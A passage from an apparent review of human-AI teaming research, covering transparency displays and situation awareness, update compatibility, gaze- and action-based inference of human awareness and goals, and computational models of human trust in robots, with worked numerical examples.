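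Whereas these studies infer understanding from choices, Selkowitz and colleagues tested it directly, using SAGAT-style questions about a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays. One showed only basic information, and the other three cumulatively added reasoning, projections and uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included projections as well as reasoning. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. Transparency made no difference to level 1 awareness or workload, and it explained only about 6% of the variance in comprehension. The result for reasoning does not quite fit the SAT model, in which level 2 information (reasoning) supports comprehension and level 3 information (projections) supports projection. Seeing a plan's projected outcome may help people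 work out why the robot chose it.

More detail can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people who guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. The agent recommended route changes with no reason, with a reason such as dense fog, or with both the reason and the age of the report. When people knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone made them less likely to accept bad advice uncritically and improved their route choices. Adding the age of the report removed these gains, perhaps because people weren't sure what to make of an hour-old fog warning. People also reported more trust with no reason, or with the extra detail, than with the reason alone, even though they made worse decisions.

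In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the benefit of giving a reason disappeared. When they received reasons, people who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than others, but reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent participants more than they helped anyone. A display that suits one operator may therefore be a poor choice for another, or for the same operator once she has more information about the routes.

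Bhaskara found that by 2017 five studies had varied the level of transparency, and only one of them had measured situation awareness. Most of the early evidence for a model built around situation awareness was therefore about whether people made better choices, and only indirectly about what they knew.

### Weaker and mixed results

Later experiments have examined more closely how transparency improves people's choices. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles with advice from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. The high-transparency display showed which environmental factors the recommender had considered and how it had calculated each score. If it had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful participant could catch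 the mistake.

With this display, participants accepted more of the good advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they rejected no more of the bad advice. Two measures from signal detection theory separate these effects. If H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, F the share of incorrect advice that she accepts, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations,

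sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means a leaning towards agreement. A hypothetical participant who accepts 80% of good advice and rejects 70% of bad advice has H = 0.80 and F = 0.30. If a new display raises H to 0.88 and leaves F unchanged, d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.70 and c moves from −0.16 to −0.33. With advice that is right 75% of the time, her overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 83.5%. She is better at telling good advice from bad, but she catches no more of the recommender's mistakes. The experiment found the same pattern. Participants became more sensitive and leaned more towards agreement, but they rejected no more of the bad advice, which may be the most important result for a safety designer.

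Half the participants in the experiment also saw how confident the recommender was on each mission. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time. Participants used the labels, since they rejected more advice, both good and bad, when confidence was lower. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so confidence information had no overall effect. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw confidence information were less likely to follow wrong advice, but low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Rejecting such advice by default was a good strategy there but would be a bad one if it were right 60% of the time, so a confidence label helps only if the person also has a correct mental model of what it means.

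Reviews link transparency to more accurate use of automation, generally without extra workload or slower decisions. But a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency reduced accuracy, making people more biased towards agreeing with advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, has pointed out a possible cause. Earlier studies supplied extra information together with a recommendation, and the recommendation may itself encourage people to agree, so his research tests the two separately. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that operators who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than operators with a fixed setting.

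The effect of transparency also depends on the type of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports power-plant experiments in which transparency helped operators with automation of individual components, but brought no such benefit with an agent that took over whole procedures. By contrast, van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found effects on both SA and performance with autonomous ship-collision avoidance. The plant result is more worrying for today's agents, which carry out long procedures, but it comes from a single experiment and a very different kind of software.

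### Scoring shared awareness

None of these scores measures shared SA, meaning whether the person and the agent understand the situation in the same way. An experimenter can measure it by asking both the same questions. A planning agent's answers can come from its stored variables and its log of reasons. The following answers are invented.

| Question | Correct answer | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
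| Which vehicle is searching? | drone | drone | drone |
| Which sector comes next? | north | north | north |
| Which factor decided the choice of vehicle? | speed | fuel | speed |
| Will fog reach the search area in ten minutes? | yes | no | no |
| Must the drone refuel before it finishes? | yes | yes | yes |
| Which sector has the commander ruled out? | east | east | none |

The operator and the agent each get four of the six questions right. They also agree on four, but both are wrong on one of these, the fog question. Their agreement is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, while their correct agreement is 3/6, or 0.5. Reporting both numbers shows how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes. The individual answers also matter, because the agent may send the drone into the forbidden eastern sector unless the operator tells it what she knows.

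Shared SA covers only the information that team members need in common, so a question about the drone's motor temperature wouldn't belong in the table if only the agent used that information. The score also gives each question equal weight, and some agreement comes from luck, since two members who both guess at a yes-or-no question will agree half the time.

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh used agreement between the human and the AI system as a crude measure of shared SA. Ninety people recruited online judged whether to land a probe on Mars, saw the AI system's verdict and then made a final decision. Some received no information about conditions such as dust storms, some viewed this information, and some also had to answer questions about it. The initial judgments of participants without the information tended to match the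 AI system's verdict 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for the others. By the final decision, agreement averaged about 90% whether or not participants had received the information.

The uninformed participants had caught up by changing their answers to match the AI system, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. But they acknowledge that the AI system was right every time, so anyone who deferred to it answered correctly. Testing with an AI system that made mistakes would have shown whether the informed participants could catch them. The experiment does show the value of collecting answers before participants see the AI system's verdict, because the difference in awareness would not have been visible in the final decisions alone.

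### When an update breaks a correct mental model

A person can learn exactly when to rely on an AI system and then become wrong overnight, because the system has changed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measured the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

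In an invented example, the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the user has learned which ones. She accepts its advice in those 80 and decides the other 20 herself. Accepting correct advice earns 1 point, accepting wrong advice loses 4, and deciding for herself earns nothing, so the team scores 80. The new version is right in 85 cases, but only 70 of them are among the original 80, so its compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. If she keeps accepting advice in the same 80 cases, the team scores 70 − (10 × 4) = 30, less than half its previous score, even though the new version is more accurate. With a fully compatible update that was also right in 85 cases, the team would still score 80, and could reach 85 once she learned which five new cases it gets right.

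Bansal and colleagues showed that an update which made the AI system more accurate could indeed reduce team performance. They also retrained models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that standard methods did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy was to add a penalty to the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right.

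A larger λ preserves more of what users have learned but sometimes lowers accuracy. The measure assumes that users rely on the old version wherever it was right. A change does less harm to users who never noticed where that was, and users who had just begun to distrust the old version may welcome it.

Language models have made the problem more common, because providers often update them while people are using them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A user who had tested it in March would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on this task in June. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of compatibility to language models adapted for particular tasks. With its training method, up to 40% fewer answers went from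 right to wrong after an update.

Both the measure and the remedy need a list of cases with known correct answers. That is reasonable for loan applications or arithmetic, but much harder for an agent that plans its own work over several days, where two versions may reach the same result in different ways. If the test cases record only whether the agent finished the job, an update could get a perfect compatibility score even though the agent no longer always asks before deleting files, as its operator had learned to expect.

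## What the AI knows about the human

An operator can check a planning agent's display or log to find out why it chose one drone over another. The agent has no such record of the operator, so it has to use evidence it can record, mainly where she looks and what she does, to estimate what she has noticed, what she understands and what she wants. Attention is the easiest of these to model because much of it depends on things a machine can measure, such as a display's position or how quickly it changes.

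### Where people look

Since 2001 Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have been developing SEEV, a model of visual attention named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates a pilot at work. For each area where the pilot might look next, such as a window or an instrument, the program computes

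P(area) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V.

The capital letters describe the area and the small letters are weights.

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event in the area catches the eye. An analyst scores it from 1, for a change that doesn't make the display brighter, to 4, for a flashing light.
- Effort (EF) is how far the eyes have to move. The program divides the angle by 90 degrees and caps the result at 1.
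- Expectancy (EX) is how often the information changes. During a steady descent the altimeter scores low, because the pilot already knows roughly what it will show.
- Value (V) is how much the area matters to the pilot's current tasks.

Gore and colleagues compute the value of each window or display from its importance to each task and the weight of that task. Suppose that avoiding a collision has a weight of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has a weight of 0.2. The front window has an importance of 0.6 for the first task and 0.1 for the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The same method gives the left window a value of 0.34 and the navigation display a value of 0.08.

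For example, suppose every weight is 1 and the pilot is looking straight ahead. The left window is 45 degrees away (effort 0.5) and has moderate expectancy (0.67), so it scores 0.67 + 0.34 − 0.5 = 0.51. The navigation display is 30 degrees away (effort 0.33) and has low expectancy (0.33), so it scores 0.08. If the display starts to flash a proximity warning, salience adds 4 to its score and the simulated eye goes there next. Scores can exceed 1, so a modeller who wants true probabilities has to rescale them.

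Wickens and Sebok report that SEEV's predictions correlated at 0.85 with how pilots distributed their attention in a realistic simulation of a 747 cockpit. An extension called N-SEEV predicts when pilots will miss an unexpected event, and Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) checked it against miss rates from 25 studies. These results describe typical pilots and are less useful for judging whether a particular pilot has seen a particular light. For that, a machine needs data on that pilot's own eyes.

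### From a glance to a probability

A system can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze from a camera pointed at her face, but the direction alone doesn't show which object she is looking at. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) describes a system that takes an image of the driver's face, together with the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in view, and predicts which of them she is looking at, or whether she is looking at the background. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) presents a similar system that uses one camera facing the driver and another facing the road to identify her gaze target in every frame.

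A perfect record of what the driver looked at would still not show what she noticed, because people sometimes look straight at something without seeing it and notice other things from the corner of an eye. *MAAD* (2021) therefore treats awareness as separate from gaze, and its model estimates awareness from a noisy gaze signal and video of the road.

Bayes' rule shows what a single glance is worth. Suppose a cyclist is approaching from the left and the car starts with a probability of 0.3 that the driver has noticed him, a figure that an attention model such as SEEV could help to set. If she has noticed him, the gaze system reports a glance at him with probability 0.8. If she hasn't, it still reports one with probability 0.2, either because it confuses the cyclist with the van beside him or because she looked without taking him in. All these numbers are invented. After one reported glance,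 the probability that she has noticed him is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

If the system reports no glance, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

Whether 0.63 is enough depends on the stakes. If failing to warn an unaware driver is 20 times as bad as needlessly warning an aware one, the car should stay silent only when the probability that she is aware exceeds about 0.95. Reaching that level takes three reported glances if their errors are independent. They may well not be, since a badly aligned camera will repeat the same error and a driver lost in thought may look three times without noticing the cyclist. The estimate should also fall over time, because a cyclist she saw four seconds ago has since moved.

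### How well gaze predicts awareness

Researchers have validated most recent gaze-based measures against driving performance, which is only indirect evidence about awareness. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving*, derived separate gaze scores for perception, comprehension and projection, and all three correlated with how well people drove in virtual reality. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, studied drivers taking back control from an automated car in a simulator. They combined pupil area and the durations of fixations and of the jumps between them, all measured in the five seconds before the takeover, into one score related to situation awareness. They then compared machine-learning models that predict how quickly a driver will react.

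Wan and colleagues ran 168 trials with 42 drivers but analysed only 108 valid trials from 27 of them, so a system that depends on such data needs a sensible way to handle unusable data. A driver may also react quickly without being aware of the situation. For example, she may brake within half a second because her foot was already on the pedal, and not know what she is braking for.

*The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) tested awareness directly. In the study, 61 anaesthesiologists wore eye trackers while they anaesthetised a simulated patient. As they inserted the breathing tube, the patient's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats a minute and an alarm sounded, among other events. The doctors answered questions about the scene immediately afterwards. For comparison, the researchers used a version of SEEV that keeps only expectancy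 and value, because the researchers thought these two should guide where an expert looks.

The model predicted well where the doctors looked, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and observed viewing times across five phases of the procedure. But doctors whose gaze fitted the model better while they inserted the tube were only slightly better at perceiving relevant events (level 1 SA), with a correlation of 0.255. Only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed the fall in heart rate. An expert who did not know who had given which answers judged that 16 doctors understood the patient's overall condition, and their gaze fitted the model no better than the others' did.

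The doctors spent more than 90% of that phase looking at the patient and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. This was close to what the model prescribed, so a machine comparing their gaze with the model would have detected little wrong. A system that only tracked whether anyone had looked at the heart-rate display would have done better here, although it would not have registered that a doctor knew of the change from hearing the monitor's tone. Grundgeiger and colleagues tested each doctor once, with few questions, so the true link could be stronger than 0.255. Even a stronger link would still concern perception, and none of these studies has shown that a gaze measure can distinguish understanding from mere looking.

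### Inferring a goal from actions

A person's actions carry more information about her intentions than her eyes do. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

To fill in the middle term, a modeller assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the cheaper way to reach a goal. A common version is

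P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of action) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each available action),

where the cost is the total effort of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the cheapest route.

Suppose a worker stands between two stations, one four steps to her left and the other four steps to her right. If she wants the left station, the trip takes four steps in total if she first steps left and six if she first steps right. With β = 1, she steps left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If she wants the right station, she steps left with probability 0.12. An observer who began with even odds gives the left station a probability of 0.88 after seeing one step to the left and 0.98 after two. With β = 0.2, which describes a much more erratic walker, the probability after two steps is only 0.69.

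Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, used a simpler rule. In their game, a person walks to one of four stations and an AI "fetcher" has to bring the right tool. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the rest. It commits to a station once the probability exceeds 0.95. With only two stations, one step is enough, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025) ≈ 0.952, and one step back restores even odds. The rule is equivalent here to β ≈ 1.5. When several stations remain equally likely, the fetcher moves in a direction that suits all of them or waits.

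Assuming that a person chooses sensibly also requires assumptions about what she knows and can do. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) studied a shopping task in which only the human knew the list and could not tell the robot, and neither could pick up every item. If a shopper leaves the flour on the shelf because she can't lift it, a robot that assumes she can lift anything will conclude that she doesn't want flour. The robot in the paper's model therefore estimates her abilities along with her goal. A person's false beliefs can also make her goal hard to infer. A worker who takes a long detour may want something at the far end of it, or may wrongly think that the short way is blocked.

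### Beliefs about beliefs

People also choose actions in order to be understood. In Amitai and colleagues' game, about 40% of the players who could not see the fetcher's guess said that they tried to signal early which station they were heading for. Such a player is acting on a belief about the fetcher's belief. An interactive POMDP handles this by adding a model of the other agent to the hidden part of the state. Its levels of nesting are:

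| Level | What the agent models |
|---|---|
| 0 | the environment only |
| 1 | the environment and a level-0 partner ("what will you do?") |
| 2 | the environment and a level-1 partner ("how are you reasoning about me?") |

Each extra level of belief about belief takes far more computation than the one below it. Suppose a modeller records every probability in steps of 0.1. A person's belief about one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the robot can lift the wine glass, then has 11 possible values. The robot's belief about her belief assigns a probability to each of those 11 values, and there are 184,756 ways to do this. Her belief about the robot's belief has roughly 10⁴⁶ possible values. Real planners don't list every possibility, but the number of possibilities still grows in the same way.

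Modellers stop the nesting at different levels. Lee and colleagues give the robot an estimate of what the person believes about its abilities, but assume that she follows a fixed policy, so the robot doesn't have to model her reasoning about it. Their robot earns extra reward when her beliefs about it are accurate. Suppose it can pick up a can 90% of the time and she starts by assuming 50%. The overlap between the two, again the sum of the smaller probability for each outcome, is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If she sees one success and revises her estimate to two thirds, the overlap rises to 0.77. The extra reward gives the robot a reason to demonstrate what it can do, or to fail on purpose, before anything depends on it. Lee and colleagues report that their approach earned higher task rewards in an experiment with 28 people.

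In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) stop at level 2, citing research on human reasoning that supports a limited depth. Solving even this model exactly is intractable, so they train an agent to approximate it. They first train level-1 players to adapt to simple level-0 players that follow fixed rules. They then freeze the level-1 players and train the level-2 agent with them as partners. The finished agent uses a learned, compressed summary of the game so far to play with partners who adapt, instead of computing nested beliefs. People may adapt in other ways, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always reason recursively.

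### Overcooked and the value of a human model

Researchers have mostly tested such agents in versions of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare dishes before time runs out. Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a research task in 2019. They found that agents trained with copies of themselves coordinated very well with each other but poorly with a model of human play learned from recorded games. Agents trained with the human model did much better with it, and somewhat better with real people. Knowledge of how people play therefore helped, although the human model was a fixed average player that didn't respond to its partner.

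The game is a limited test of teamwork because the agent could do most of the cooking by itself in the human-AI games that *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports. The agent's knowledge of its human partner could therefore hardly raise the team's score. Human-AI team scores stayed level over repeated games, and the agent's work probably hid any improvement by the humans. Pairs of humans, who had to develop a joint strategy from nothing, improved over the same period.

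Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had a human and an agent driven by the language model GPT-4o mini make burgers together in a kitchen game. "Mutual" theory of mind means that each side forms a model of the other. The agent had an optional module that read the game's history every 75 time steps and wrote a short description of the human's habits, for example that she dealt with the most urgent orders first. Another part of the agent used this description to adjust its plans. The 68 people in the final analysis played three games with the module and three without it, and weren't told which agent had it. They were split into groups that differed in who could send messages. The best scores, averaged over each group, were as follows.

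| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Human only | 176 | 169 |
| Agent only | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores, but with it people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them. The effect size was 0.34 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. When Zhang and colleagues asked how they could tell, people tended to point to coordination, such as the agent not repeating work they had already started. Scores were lowest with two-way messaging. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and they said messaging distracted them from the cooking.

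The scores may have stayed flat because the human partner already compensates for an agent that doesn't adapt. Zhang and colleagues separately paired the agent with a rule-based partner that couldn't adapt, and scores averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this conclusive, but chance could account for the difference of 20.5 points, which has a standard error of about 12.5 because each average comes from only ten games with widely varying scores. The module was also slow, with time for only six updates to its description in a 500-step game, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024. A faster and more capable agent might do better with the same design.

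Amitai and colleagues tested a different form of help, which was showing players the fetcher's guess about their goal. The fetcher inferred the goal whether or not players could see its guess. Among 279 players, those who saw the guess all the time or on request finished in about as many steps as those who never saw it, and the groups didn't differ reliably in satisfaction or workload. The paper's claim that sharing the guess made collaboration feel better is based on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Players who saw the guess described more deliberate attempts to steer the fetcher. These comments are weaker evidence for a gap between feeling and performance than Zhang and colleagues' result, which came from a questionnaire given to players who didn't know which agent they had.

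*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025), a critique of this field, concludes from the lack of an effect on performance that good collaboration requires only that both sides can adapt to each other, not that the AI system has a theory of mind. It also claims that pretending otherwise might make teams worse. The results don't support this second claim, because scores fell with two-way messaging whether or not the agent had the module.

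Biswas and colleagues' level-2 agent did improve performance. In their kitchen, the team has to cook one of three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players, and the players can't talk. If they choose different recipes, they deliver nothing. Twenty-five people played with this agent and with PACE, a rival agent designed to identify what kind of partner it has. They completed 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE, and rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive. Players' sense of being understood rose along with performance, probably because no one can do well in this kitchen without anticipating the other player. Zhang and colleagues' layout rewarded coordination but did not require it, so an agent could become a more considerate partner without the team serving many more burgers.

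The comparison does not establish what made the difference. In simulation, PACE succeeded with adaptive partners in 56% of episodes after its usual training and in 83% after training with partners that adapt, about the same as the 82% for Biswas and colleagues' own design. The difference therefore seems to come from the training partners. What the agent learned from them also relies less on inferring its partner's intentions than the theory suggests. When its partner could cook every recipe, the agent usually committed to one first, within a few steps, and the partner followed. Such an early, obvious choice is easy to understand, which may have helped the human players as much as anything the agent inferred about them.

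### Individual differences and privacy

These estimates all depend on numbers that vary from person to person. An experienced driver may take in a cyclist with a brief glance that would tell a learner very little, so the 0.8 and 0.2 in the glance example would be wrong for at least one of them. β also varies between people. *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of takeovers, shows how much stable differences between drivers matter. Using tests of visual attention and executive abilities taken outside the simulator, a model correctly classified 70.8% of takeovers as successes or failures. It recognised 79.4% of the successes but only 60.4% of the failures.

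These figures would be worse on the road, where failures are rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 takeovers failed, the model would flag about 60 of them, along with about 185 successful ones, so about three out of four warnings would be false. The study suggests adding what drivers look at just before the takeover, which would at least base the prediction on the present situation as well as on the person.

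A machine can learn a person's habits by watching her for longer, but that makes the privacy problem worse. A car can check whether the driver has seen the cyclist by processing each frame and then deleting it, but to learn how she scans a junction it has to keep a profile of her. The same profile may show that she is often tired on Mondays or that her attention has declined over the past year. An employer could use it to discipline her, or an insurer to argue that a crash was her fault. The European Union's 2019 vehicle safety regulation limits this by barring attention-warning systems from continuously recording or keeping more data than they need, and by requiring them to delete the data after processing. An office agent that infers intentions from every click raises the same problem, and its record covers far more of a person's working life.

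Being watched can also change the behaviour that the estimates rely on. A driver who learns that looking at the road silences an alarm may look up briefly without taking anything in. If this raises the probability of a reported glance from 0.2 to 0.5 when a driver hasn't noticed the cyclist, the same glance now raises the probability that she has seen him only from 0.3 to 0.41.

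## How human trust in an AI is modelled

A machine can estimate a person's trust from the causes of that trust, mainly how well the machine has performed while the person was watching, and from its effects, such as whether the person lets the machine carry on or takes over. The models below treat trust as a hidden number that links these causes and effects. They differ in which evidence they use and in how the number changes after a success or a failure. Some also let a robot choose its actions based partly on the person's trust.

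Most experiments have measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) calls this the "snapshot" view and points out that it misses how trust changes over time. Two people may give the same final rating when one has been losing trust for an hour and the other has been gaining it.

### Trust as a time series

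John Lee and Neville Moray developed an early model of how trust changes, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers, some of which developed faults. In its general form, the model is

trust(t) = φ × trust(t − 1) + a₁ × performance(t) + a₂ × performance(t − 1) + b₁ × fault(t) + b₂ × fault(t − 1) + noise.

Later papers call this model ARMAV, for autoregressive moving average vector. The number φ sets how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If φ is 0.7, b₂ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, trust is still 14 points lower one trial later, about 10 points lower after two and about 5 after four. In the experiments, the effects of a fault on operators did spread over several trials.

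Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators' choice between manual and automatic control of a plant depended on their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. A time-series model with trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Some of that close fit comes from the individual biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. An AI system therefore can't infer from an operator's switch to manual control alone whether she has lost trust in the system or gained confidence in herself.

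Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so a machine could use how often they check as another sign of trust. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (2006), Gao and Lee later modelled reliance as a series of decisions in which the operator's preference for automatic or manual control keeps evolving.

### Estimating trust every few seconds

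Lee and Moray's model needs regular trust ratings to fit its coefficients, but a busy operator can't provide one every few seconds. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek addressed this in *OPTIMo* (2015), short for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probability models in which the hidden state at each moment depends on the previous one.

Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, gives the model in full and tests it. (This is Anqi Xu, a roboticist, not the Xu of the human-centred frameworks.) In the test, a vision program steers a simulated drone along coastlines, roads and forest paths. A supervisor watches the camera view and steers by hand when the program goes wrong. Every three seconds, the model first predicts how the drone's performance has changed her trust:

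expected trust = previous trust + ω_b + ω_p × p + ω_d × (p − previous p).

Here p is 1 if the program found a boundary to follow throughout the interval and 0 if it never did. The three weights belong to one particular supervisor. The model then checks this prediction against what she did:

P(she takes over) = S(w₀ + w₁ × trust + w₂ × change in trust + w₃ × outside cause),

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The outside cause covers takeovers that have nothing to do with trust, such as steering the drone towards the next coastline on the list. The supervisor can also press buttons to report that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and she rates it after each session. The model can use these reports when they arrive, but doesn't need them at every step.

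With the weights Xu fitted for one participant, trust rises by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls by 0.0118 when the program first fails and by 0.0089 for each further three-second interval of failure. The predicted probability that this participant takes over is 0.996 when trust is steady at 0.8 and practically zero when it is steady at 0.9. But a drop in trust of only 0.004 also makes a takeover almost certain, even when trust starts at 1. Since a first failure lowers expected trust by about three times that amount, the model predicts a takeover at nearly every failure, whatever the level of trust. This participant's takeovers are therefore good evidence that trust has just fallen, but they reveal little about how high it was.

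Evidence about trust can also conflict. If the drone keeps failing while an inattentive supervisor keeps reporting that she has gained trust, the model's probability distribution over her trust may have two peaks, one at high trust and one at low, which a single average would hide.

Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers, fitting it to each person's first five sessions and predicting their trust ratings in the next five. Its typical (root mean square) error was 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. A version of Lee and Moray's model that used the drone's own failure reports and was fitted to each person had an error of 0.32. When Xu fitted that model to all participants together and added an outside measure of the drone's accuracy, its error fell to 0.14, slightly lower than that of the three-second version of OPTIMo. The predictions were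 significantly correlated with the ratings for only a third of participants, although five test ratings per person are too few to support strong conclusions.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's simpler model describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameters work like running totals of good and bad experience. Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The predicted trust is the mean, α / (α + β).

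Suppose a person starts with α = β = 2 and a failure counts twice as much as a success, so w_s = 1 and w_f = 2.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Success | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Success | 5 | 2 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Failure | 5 | 4 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |

The failure cancels about three quarters of the trust gained from the three successes. Each success adds less trust than the one before because it is added to a larger total. For the same reason, a failure after 30 successes would lower trust only from 0.94 to 0.89.

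Even with these weights, a success can change trust more than a failure does if the person already expects the robot to fail. For example, if α is 2 and β is 8, trust is 0.20. A success then raises it by 0.07, and a failure lowers it by 0.03.

If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f).

With equal weights, this is r. With failures counting double, trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time settles at only 0.67. If the person uses this figure as her estimate of the robot's chance of clearing the wine glass, she will keep stepping in, because under the points scheme letting it try is worthwhile only above 0.75. The robot would need a reliability of about 0.86 for her to let it try. More experience won't correct the error, since the formula already gives her trust after unlimited experience.

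Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. They predicted each person's ratings from the drones' record, that person's first ten ratings, a new rating every ten trials after that, and the patterns of the other 38 people. The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

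This ranking doesn't show that OPTIMo is the worse model in general, because Guo and Yang compared all three on the same data by limiting them to the robot's performance history, which left out the takeovers OPTIMo was designed to use. In Xu's comparison, which included takeovers, OPTIMo outperformed most versions of Lee and Moray's model. The Beta model also benefited from the regular ratings. Its error rose to 0.085 with a new rating every 25 trials and fell to 0.059 with one every two.

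Most participants' trust changed early on and then settled, as the model assumes. Guo and Yang call these participants Bayesian decision makers. They call a second group oscillators, because their trust kept swinging, and a third group disbelievers, because their trust stayed very low throughout, including four people who reported almost none. A robot could waste a lot of effort trying to gain a disbeliever's trust, so it may be useful to recognise one early.

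The model assumes that the robot's ability never changes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 35 of its first 50 tasks, and the trust of the person in the table reaches 0.54. If a software fix then makes the robot faultless, 20 successes in a row raise her trust only to 0.64. A real person who knew about the fix might raise her trust much sooner. A modeller could give older experience less weight, but then trust would never fully settle on one value.

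*TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams of several people and robots, in which a person also hears about a robot from colleagues. She compares a colleague's reported trust with her own previous trust and updates her totals accordingly. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully and as a single number, so it doesn't cover a colleague who overstates his trust in a robot to avoid working with it.

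### Planning with trust

An estimate of a person's trust in a robot is useful only if the robot can act on it. The table-clearing robot uses Chen and colleagues' trust-POMDP to choose which object to pick up next, based on its estimate of the person's trust. The trust-POMDP combines a model of how trust changes with a model of how trust affects the person's choices.

Trust, written θ, runs from 1 to 7. After each outcome e, the next value follows a normal distribution:

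new θ ~ N(a_e × θ + b_e, σ_e).

Each outcome has its own coefficients, so dropping the fish can may affect trust differently from lifting a bottle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure has a = 0.6 and b = 0.9. Trust then falls on average from 4 to 3.3, a loss of 0.7, or from 6 to 4.5, a loss of 1.5. In the fitted model, failure also lowered trust more when trust was high, while success raised it. When the person stepped in, her trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

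The second part of the model turns trust into a choice. For each object, the person's belief that the robot will succeed is S(γθ + η), with γ and η fitted separately for each object. She then weighs the points:

P(she lets the robot try) = S(belief × points for success + (1 − belief) × points for failure).

The table gives the points and the resulting probabilities for two levels of belief.

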